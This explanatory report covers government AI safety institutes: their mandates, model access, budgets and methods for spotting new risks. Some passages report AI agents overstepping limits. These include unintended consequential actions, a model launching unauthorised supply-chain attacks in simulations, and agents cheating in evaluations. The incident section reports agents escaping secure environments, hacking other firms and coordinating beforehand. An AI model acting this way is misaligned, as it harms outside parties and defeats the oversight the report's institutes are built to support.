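# How public AI safety institutes find new risks and work with universities and standards bodies

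## The public institutes and what they are for

AI safety institutes are state-funded bodies that study what advanced AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. The first two, one British and one American, date from November 2023. Other governments followed over the next two years, and the European Union gave similar work to a regulator. Most of these bodies cannot order a company to do anything. They test models, pay for research, publish advice on testing, and report to ministers.

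Governments set up public AI safety institutes because they relied on AI companies for nearly everything they knew about AI. A developer holds the model, its training records and the results of internal tests, including tests it never publishes. It also loses money if a test result delays a release. Its results may still be accurate, but an official who has only the company's account has no good way to tell whether the tests were done carefully.

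Knowledge is lopsided in the other direction too. People with security clearances know how nuclear and biological weapons work, and they cannot simply share this with a software company. In November 2024 the US institute therefore formed a task force on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency that houses the US institute.)

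In September 2026, the UK's minister for AI gave Parliament the UK institute's own measurements of how fast models were improving at cyber tasks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The figures therefore did not come from a company with a model to sell. Most institutes are only partly independent of developers, though, because they can test only what developers agree to hand over.

### Some terms

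Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is unremarkable now. Governments that need a firm boundary define it differently. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that, under a US order of June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models count by using a secret benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross the EU threshold, but a small, efficient model may fall below it despite being capable. The US method measures ability directly, but developers cannot check the result themselves, so the framework lets them ask whether a model they are still building is likely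 to count.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations test ability, such as whether a model can write working malware, and others test tendency, such as whether it will write malware when a user asks or cheat when a task is too hard. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other.

An emerging risk is a possible harm that comes from new AI abilities or uses and for which there is still little evidence. In an example from Narayan's statement, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all reported incidents over the summer of 2026 in which AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. These incidents are worrying, but there are too few of them to establish how often such things happen or how bad they could get.

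Guidance is recommended practice that an institute publishes on its own authority and that nobody has to follow. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted through its own voting procedure. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations should manage their AI systems, which national standards bodies voted on before it was published in 2023. NIST has "standards" in its name, but most of what it publishes about AI is guidance. Formal standards are also usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to them.

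### The main bodies

The table gives the year each government announced or opened its institute. The host listed is the original one, except for the British and American institutes.

| Body | Host | Founded | Main task | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Cabinet Office since July 2026; before that, the science and technology department | 2023 | Tests frontier models, researches safeguards, informs ministers | None |
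| US centre (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | 2023 | Tests US and foreign models for national security risks; writes guidelines; acts as industry's contact point | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | Carries out and funds research | None |
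| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | Develops evaluation methods and guides; links ministries | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | Evaluates models, researches risks | None of its own |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | Researches testing, especially of complete AI systems | None |
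| France's INESIA | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | 2025 | Coordinates existing state laboratories and agencies | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2025 | Monitors and tests AI, advises government | None |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when it joined the Network in 2024 | – | Takes part in the Network's joint work | None |
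| IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry | 2025 | Shares out research projects among universities and other partners | None |

Unlike the other institutes, the EU AI Office enforces a law, the EU AI Act. On the Act's timetable, its powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, provides a legal basis for the country's institute, but the powers in that law belong to the science ministry.

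All the bodies in the table except India's belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on the list either. The members finished their first joint guidance at a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. The smaller institutes are also active, though more on methods than on high-profile tests of new models. Around the time of the Seoul meeting, the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each published a paper on an open problem in testing: what evaluators should disclose, what they should prioritize when resources are short, and how to test a whole AI product instead of only the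 model inside it.

### New names and new mandates

In November 2023 the UK held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm. The British and American governments announced their institutes around the time of the summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group agreed to link such institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

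In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with a security side, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. These changes narrowed its work modestly. UK AISI still lists public safety alongside national security among the subjects of its evaluations. It also works on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if alignment has failed), neither of which fits a narrow idea of security.

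The United States went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, initials that Canada's institute already used. The centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact with the government for testing, according to NIST (2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists other duties, including assessing the state of international AI competition and the adoption of foreign AI systems. The centre's present task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems. It makes the centre an advocate as well as a tester, with a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign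 governments".

Much of the testing continued after the renaming. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would go on evaluating capabilities and risks, and it did. The TRAINS task force grew, and NIST has announced joint tests with UK AISI under both the old name and the new one. A series of assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai reflects the new interest in foreign systems.

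Under its mandate, the American centre is to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A strict reading would exclude most emerging risks, which are by definition still hard to demonstrate. The centre seems to read the phrase more broadly, since it has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations and, in autumn 2026, issued practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models.

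At the end of 2025 the Network dropped "safety" as well and took its present name, but its ten members stayed the same. The new name describes the Network's work better, since the members work together mainly to compare ways of measuring.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the UK institute. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The institute kept its name. The Cabinet Office is at the centre of government, so the institute is now closer to the prime minister, though further from some of its old colleagues. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, points out that frontier and emerging technologies went to the business department,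 and doubts that the minister for AI will oversee much of this from day to day. Testing continued after the move, and in October Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Ministers were also considering rules on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, which would give the government information without relying on developers to volunteer it.

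On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". In the industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that outperforms people at almost everything, but the order uses the term far more broadly. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

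The order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language, including a federal definition of the new term. Meanwhile, usage is uneven. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found a State Department page that uses both terms, and an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" that lists 12 projects, half with "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

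The order gave the US centre its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work looks the same. SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reproduced the opening of the 2025 task list. The present version replaces "AI" with "SI" and a mention of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff", but the duties are the same. The centre's website still carries a "CAISI" assessment below the CAISSI heading, so anyone who looks up its work will meet all three names for one office, and can read "SI" in its recent documents as AI.

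### From access to policy

The institutes go by different names but work in roughly the same way. An institute first needs access to a model, preferably before its public release, and staff with the skills to study it. The staff scan research, incident reports and the models themselves for early signs of new harms. If they notice that AI agents are getting better at breaking into computer networks, for example, they write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how that ability could lead to a particular harm, such as an amateur shutting down a hospital. They use the risk model to decide which steps to test, and build an evaluation around them. University groups and other outside researchers supply expertise that the institute lacks, or take on questions that would take too long for its own timetable. Once a test method has been shown to work, the institute can publish it as guidance, which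 a standards body may later turn into a formal standard. Ministers, legislators and developers decide what to do about the results, often before the standard exists, because a standard takes years to develop and a new model takes months. A test meant for one danger can also reveal another, and the staff then start again with a new risk model.

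## Getting models, staff and money

To study a new danger, an institute needs a model in which the danger might show up and people who know how to look for it. It can use money to hire those people, to some extent, but it can't buy an unreleased model, which only the developer can supply.

### Early access, late access and open weights

Testing is most useful before release, because the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch. Developers often give testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An ordinary commercial model refuses to help make a nerve agent, so testing it mostly measures how well it refuses. Testing the version with weaker or no safeguards shows what the model can do, and so what a criminal could get from it by getting around its refusals. However, testers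 may have to hurry, and the developer may keep changing the model after they finish.

After a model is released, an institute can buy access like any other customer. It can take its time and test the product that people use. But the safeguards stay on unless the developer agrees to lift them, and any dangerous ability is already available to customers.

Anyone can download and change the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Testers therefore need nobody's consent, can remove the safeguards themselves, and can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. The US centre has assessed three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two from Z.ai, according to NIST. But unless the developer shares the weights early, testers get them when everyone else does, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Open-weight models also lag behind closed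 ones. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an institute that could test only open-weight models would learn of new abilities late.

### What the developers have signed

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, MeriTalk reports. They set up a framework for NIST to receive each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within months, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

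The US centre later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The published terms cover testing before and after release, joint research, information-sharing and work in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

NIST's announcement does not set a minimum time for testing or define which models a company must submit. It also does not specify who decides whether to publish a result, or what happens if the centre finds something serious shortly before a launch. The only remedy it mentions is "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service says the earlier agreements provided no public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers.

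The US order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. It also rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency (NSA) is among the lead agencies, while NIST has only a consulting role.

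Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the scheme works. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, which leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, with government agencies keeping the final decision.

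British arrangements are looser still. By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before release on a voluntary basis. In December 2025 it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that extended an existing collaboration. A partnership with Microsoft followed on 5 May 2026, the day of the American announcement. It covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI-related harm. Such memoranda normally record intentions and create no legal duty. They can bring testers into closer contact with a company's engineers, but do not by themselves give testers a right to test the company's next model.

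### Testing without handing anything over

Some tests are hard to run even when the government and the company are both willing. Suppose a government laboratory has written questions about nuclear weapons design. It cannot send them to a software company, and the company does not want to copy its most valuable model onto a government computer.

In March 2026 the US centre signed a research agreement on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing across organisations that do not want to share their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous measurement even when the data, model or test questions must stay confidential. In the nuclear example, the two sides might agree in advance on a program that puts the questions to the model, then run it where neither could read the other's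 material. Both would receive only the score.

The agreement also covers more routine confidential information, such as a company's records of how its staff use AI, which researchers need to measure effects on productivity. It is an agreement to study methods and does not give the centre access to any developer's model. If the methods work, they will remove one good reason for refusing access, but a company that does not want outside testing can still refuse.

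### Budgets and people

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US centre, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, in a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it includes a year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The president has requested $27 million for 2027, with most of the increase for rapid tests of frontier systems and assessments of foreign ones. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though Congress would still have to appropriate the money if the bill passed.

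ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, still puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, or about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI, although the UK's economy is much smaller.

Headcounts are harder to establish. UK AISI reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers in May 2024, but that figure is too old to be a good guide to its present size. The US centre's budget gives a rough upper limit on its staff. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary near the top of the ordinary federal scale plus 80 per cent for other costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and leaves nothing for computing, though staff on loan would add to the number.

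IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary have assigned to it. To get there, it sorted the tasks into four groups and worked out the staff for each, after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in similar bodies:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
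| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, links with industry | $10.2 million |

These add up to $52 million, or about 150 people at $350,000 each. IFP then adds one support post for every six to ten technical ones, and 10 per cent for overheads. It adds another 10 per cent to that total for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing.

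These percentages give $74 million to $79 million, a little below the headline figure of $84 million. The same document describes that figure as "at least" $84 million in one place and "up to" $84 million in another, so it is best read as approximate.

Two of IFP's assumptions matter more than the rounding. IFP based its staffing on UK AISI's, so the similarity between its total and the British budget is not independent support for the estimate. It also assumes that an evaluation can run for many years before it needs major changes. That looks optimistic, because UK AISI finds that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every few months. If evaluations become outdated sooner than IFP expects, $84 million is too little. IFP also estimated that a smaller version of the centre would cost $26 million, close to the president's request. The smaller centre would run basic tests on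 new models but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

A larger budget does not guarantee that an institute can recruit and keep staff. UK AISI has recruited well despite paying less than private companies, and it opened an office in San Francisco, close to many developers. The US centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was filling in as director, according to ABC News.

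### Borrowing experts from other agencies

The US centre could not plausibly afford its own specialists in every kind of weapon, so it borrows them through the TRAINS taskforce, which it chairs. Member agencies contribute specialists, technical facilities and other resources, and work together on new tests, joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. NIST says the subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. This arrangement lets a nuclear laboratory help write a test and judge the answers without passing its secrets to a developer.

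Borrowing experts from other agencies also saves money. IFP expects the departments of energy and homeland security to help develop the weapons tests, so it gives the centre fewer staff. But borrowed experts still work for their own agencies, which can call them back in a crisis, when the centre needs them most. A strong partner may also take over the work. The NSA was a founding member of TRAINS through the Department of Defense, and the June order now gives it the leading role in judging models' cyber abilities.

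### Can an institute that depends on goodwill be independent?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill. This gives the institute a reason to keep its findings mild, even if no developer makes a threat, because a developer it offends can decline to work with it next time.

UK AISI's published findings do not look especially mild. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence against the objection that institutes soften their findings, but limited evidence, because outsiders cannot see what an institute has toned down or left out.

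Dependence has more visibly damaged access itself. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said that these were American companies and that the US wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, the second time in a month it had declined to submit one, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The companies may now share their models with Britain but are still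 not required to.

One reply to the objection is that compulsion would make developers less candid. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require engineers to explain a strange result or mention a problem that the testers have not thought of. UK AISI also tests the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally by attacking them, which few legislators would have known to require. Under a legal duty, a company's lawyers would have reason to supply only what the law requires, especially if an answer could lead to a fine.

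The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in AI so far. The EU AI Office, whose powers are still new, may eventually provide some. The reply also assumes that a government must choose between compulsory access and voluntary cooperation. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as a working model and a few weeks to test it, and leave closer cooperation voluntary. That seems better than relying on goodwill alone, which is least reliable when a test might delay a valuable product. A proposal in Parliament would create a statutory right of access, but such a right might still have done little for UK AISI in September, when Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the US.

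The US centre differs because its government has other ways to put pressure on companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Cooperation with such a government is not entirely voluntary, even if the agreements say it is. The centre's harder problem may be staying independent of politicians. White House officials recently asked its leaders to report informally to them, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the closer connection might bring it more money.

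### Signs that access is failing

The quickest way to check whether an institute has access to a model is to read the launch announcement. Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that only a set of US organisations could use it, which showed that the British testers had no copy. If an institute used to publish tests of closed models around their launch and now publishes them weeks later, using the version on public sale, it has probably lost early access.

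An institute that loses access to models may also turn to open-weight models and general methods, which it can study without permission. The American case shows why such a shift should be interpreted with care. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. NIST has since published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, practices for handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The models it has publicly assessed since mid-2025 are Chinese, but it has also tested unreleased American ones. The cause may be secrecy rather than lost access, since its agreements allow classified testing.

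The hardest change to notice is a gradual worsening of access terms. Testers still get every model, but they have fewer days with each one or receive it with the safeguards switched on. A good test report gives the model version, the test dates and which safeguards were on. If an institute stops including those details, readers have reason to ask what access it was given.

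## Looking for early signs of new risks

Once an institute has obtained a model, it still has to decide what to look for. It may have only a few weeks, and it cannot build a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Institutes therefore practise horizon scanning, the regular search for early signs of new risks. They read expert reviews, interview researchers, collect data on how people use AI, go through incident reports, and talk to the police and the security services. Experts can warn about an ability years before it exists, but they are often wrong. Crime figures are harder to dispute, but they only become available after someone has been harmed.

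### Expert reviews and forecasts

The widest-ranging review is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the Bletchley Park summit. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired a writing team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Specialists commented on early drafts. The full draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China, which is outside the Network, but not the United States.

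The governments' nominees could give technical feedback but had no veto. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations, and Bengio took final responsibility. This protects the review fairly well from government influence, but the review is not separate from the institutes, since nine of the 14 people in its secretariat came from UK AISI.

Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This definition depends on where a risk comes from rather than how much evidence there is for it, so their review covers both AI-generated fraud, which already has many victims, and loss of control over AI systems, for which the evidence is mostly laboratory work and theory. The first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second leaves these to other bodies, so an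 institute that relied on it would learn little about new harms of those kinds.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma": AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. A good review eases the dilemma a little by showing which claims rest on measured harm and which on theory. But reviews are slow, and this one covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the AI agent incidents of summer 2026.

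The review uses scenarios and forecasts to consider the years ahead. A scenario describes one way things could go, usually without a probability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours but still need a lot of checking. If it slows, they are useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, they can complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues treat all four as plausible. An institute can check whether its plans would work in each scenario, but the scenarios do not help it decide which one to prepare for first.

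The review cites several numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists who are skilled at prediction. In one pilot study, the experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024, while the superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

Unlike scenarios, forecasts can turn out wrong, and some of these already have. Experts gave even odds that AI would score 75 per cent by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier. The experts were right to expect progress but expected it years too late, which is a serious error for anyone who uses forecasts to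 decide when to start work on a test.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking specific indicators of ability because forecasting methods are limited. Indicators also go out of date. The review, published in April, put frontier models well below experts on FrontierMath, five months before a model achieved a near-perfect score.

### Asking researchers what models cannot do yet

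Interviews can bring out opinions that researchers have not put into a paper. In the UK AISI study *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked what stood between the models of September 2025 and AI that could automate most cognitive work. They read the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its researchers. They identified eight indicators of progress, and for each they assessed the evidence so far and suggested what else to watch.

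AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) reports that models did well on tasks where researchers can easily check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. They did worse on work such as business strategy, where the results may take years to appear. They struggled with long tasks and messy environments, were sometimes confidently wrong, learned little as they worked and rarely had original scientific ideas. In one experiment, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine, which did not make a profit.

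The most useful part for horizon scanning is the list of signs to watch. If a model won an essay prize with human judges, that would suggest progress on work that is hard to check. If more AI-generated hypotheses held up, or leading journals accepted papers written by AI, that would suggest original insight. An institute can look for such signs every month at little cost, and they may appear before anyone has misused the ability. Some signs have already appeared. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the finding about original ideas no longer holds in that field.

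The study's main weakness is its choice of experts. AISI says it mostly interviewed people who think that scaling up current models will be enough to reach such AI. A sceptic might have ranked a different obstacle first, or pointed to dangers from systems built differently. AISI says it had earlier paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to interview AI researchers about their differing predictions on the automation of AI research. That is a better way to find out where experts disagree. Neither set of interviews can show what customers or criminals will do with a new ability.

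### Counting the tools that agents use

Developers hold most records of how people use AI. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented 30 widely deployed agents because there were no clear answers to basic questions, such as where agents are used and what guardrails they have.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, worked around the missing records by counting tools. An agent can send an email or move money only if it has access to software that does so. Developers often provide this access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and many of them publish the connecting programs, called MCP servers, on public websites. Stein, who works at UK AISI and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then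 used a language model to filter out entries that were not servers. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

The language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Stein had people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning label samples without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it 81 per cent of the time. To estimate how much was at stake, Stein matched each tool to an occupation in a US government database, in which workers rate how much their decisions affect others. Download figures, available for 3,854 of the servers, gave a rough measure of popularity.

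The number of public tools for AI agents rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Software work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. The share of downloads that were action tools rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Agents have also begun to help build tools for other agents. The share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 to 62 per cent in 13 months.

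Most action tools support medium-stakes work, but high-stakes financial occupations had more of these tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse. The monitor is part of a collaboration between UK AISI and the Bank of England, and Stein presents the payments work as a way for financial regulators to spot such trends early.

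Tool counts seem to give a few months' warning. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar tool on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein compares this method with three others:

| Source | Early? | Wide coverage? | Covers high-stakes uses? | Easy to obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
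| News, job adverts and company websites | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Interviews and surveys of regulated companies | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Usage data from AI providers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

It makes sense to start with the early sources that take little effort to check, then use them to decide whom to interview and which usage data to request. Stein recommends roughly this.

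Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a programmer may install a payment tool, try it once and forget about it. Many servers contain several tools, and Stein had to count each download as a use of all of them. On one of the two download registries, 13 servers accounted for 79 per cent of downloads, so a mistake about a single popular server could shift the totals. The figures also leave out private tools, such as those a bank builds for itself. The direction of the trend is more reliable than any one percentage, especially since tools from registered companies show the same shift towards action.

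Counting tool downloads may also work only for a short time. A payment tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser could be ordering groceries or stealing from a bank account, and the download count would be the same. Stein expects tool counts to show less about particular sectors as general-purpose tools spread, and to stop being useful if agents make their own tools as needed.

UK AISI also wants to follow AI use in other critical sectors. In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the institute planned to combine usage figures with interviews, case studies and field observation. Its *Navigating the uncharted* (July 2025) named four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on it, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The institute also wants to track "unapproved" uses. For example, an engineer at an electricity company might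 paste readings into a chatbot without telling anyone. No public registry will record that, so the institute has to find people who will talk about it.

### Incident reports

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong, so they come later than forecasts or tool counts but need less guesswork. Officials are still working out what counts as an AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, proposes two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the use or malfunction of AI causes harm, as when a model helps a criminal make a bioweapon or encourages a user's delusions. NIST plans to update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations on misuse and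 malfunction.

The working definition of an AI-induced incident requires that harm occurred, which makes it less useful for horizon scanning. An institute would want to know about an agent that tried and failed to break out of a test environment, even though it harmed nobody. British ministers have been considering a scheme that would include near misses and so catch such cases.

At the same workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. Its slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe sharing as continuous and mutual, and a report as a formal notice to an authority after the event. The Forum warned against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for proper analysis. Its members have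 an obvious interest in light reporting duties, but the warning about sharing is a good one, because engineers are likely to keep an odd result to themselves if they think mentioning it will start a legal process.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public database that draws on news coverage. Bengio and colleagues use it to show that monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content, such as deepfake pornography, have risen significantly since 2021. The database is quick and covers many countries. But a rising count can mean more harm, more press interest or both, and victims of fraud or sexual abuse often say nothing out of embarrassment or fear. Surveys avoid part of this problem. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Surveys can also give a rate, which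 a collection of cases cannot, but only for harms that researchers already know to ask about.

Outsiders learn about incidents inside AI companies only when someone discloses them, and the first account is rarely complete. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. One target, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It emerged later that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. An institute that set its priorities from the first reports would have missed this cooperation, which was arguably the most worrying part.

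### Police, security and intelligence partners

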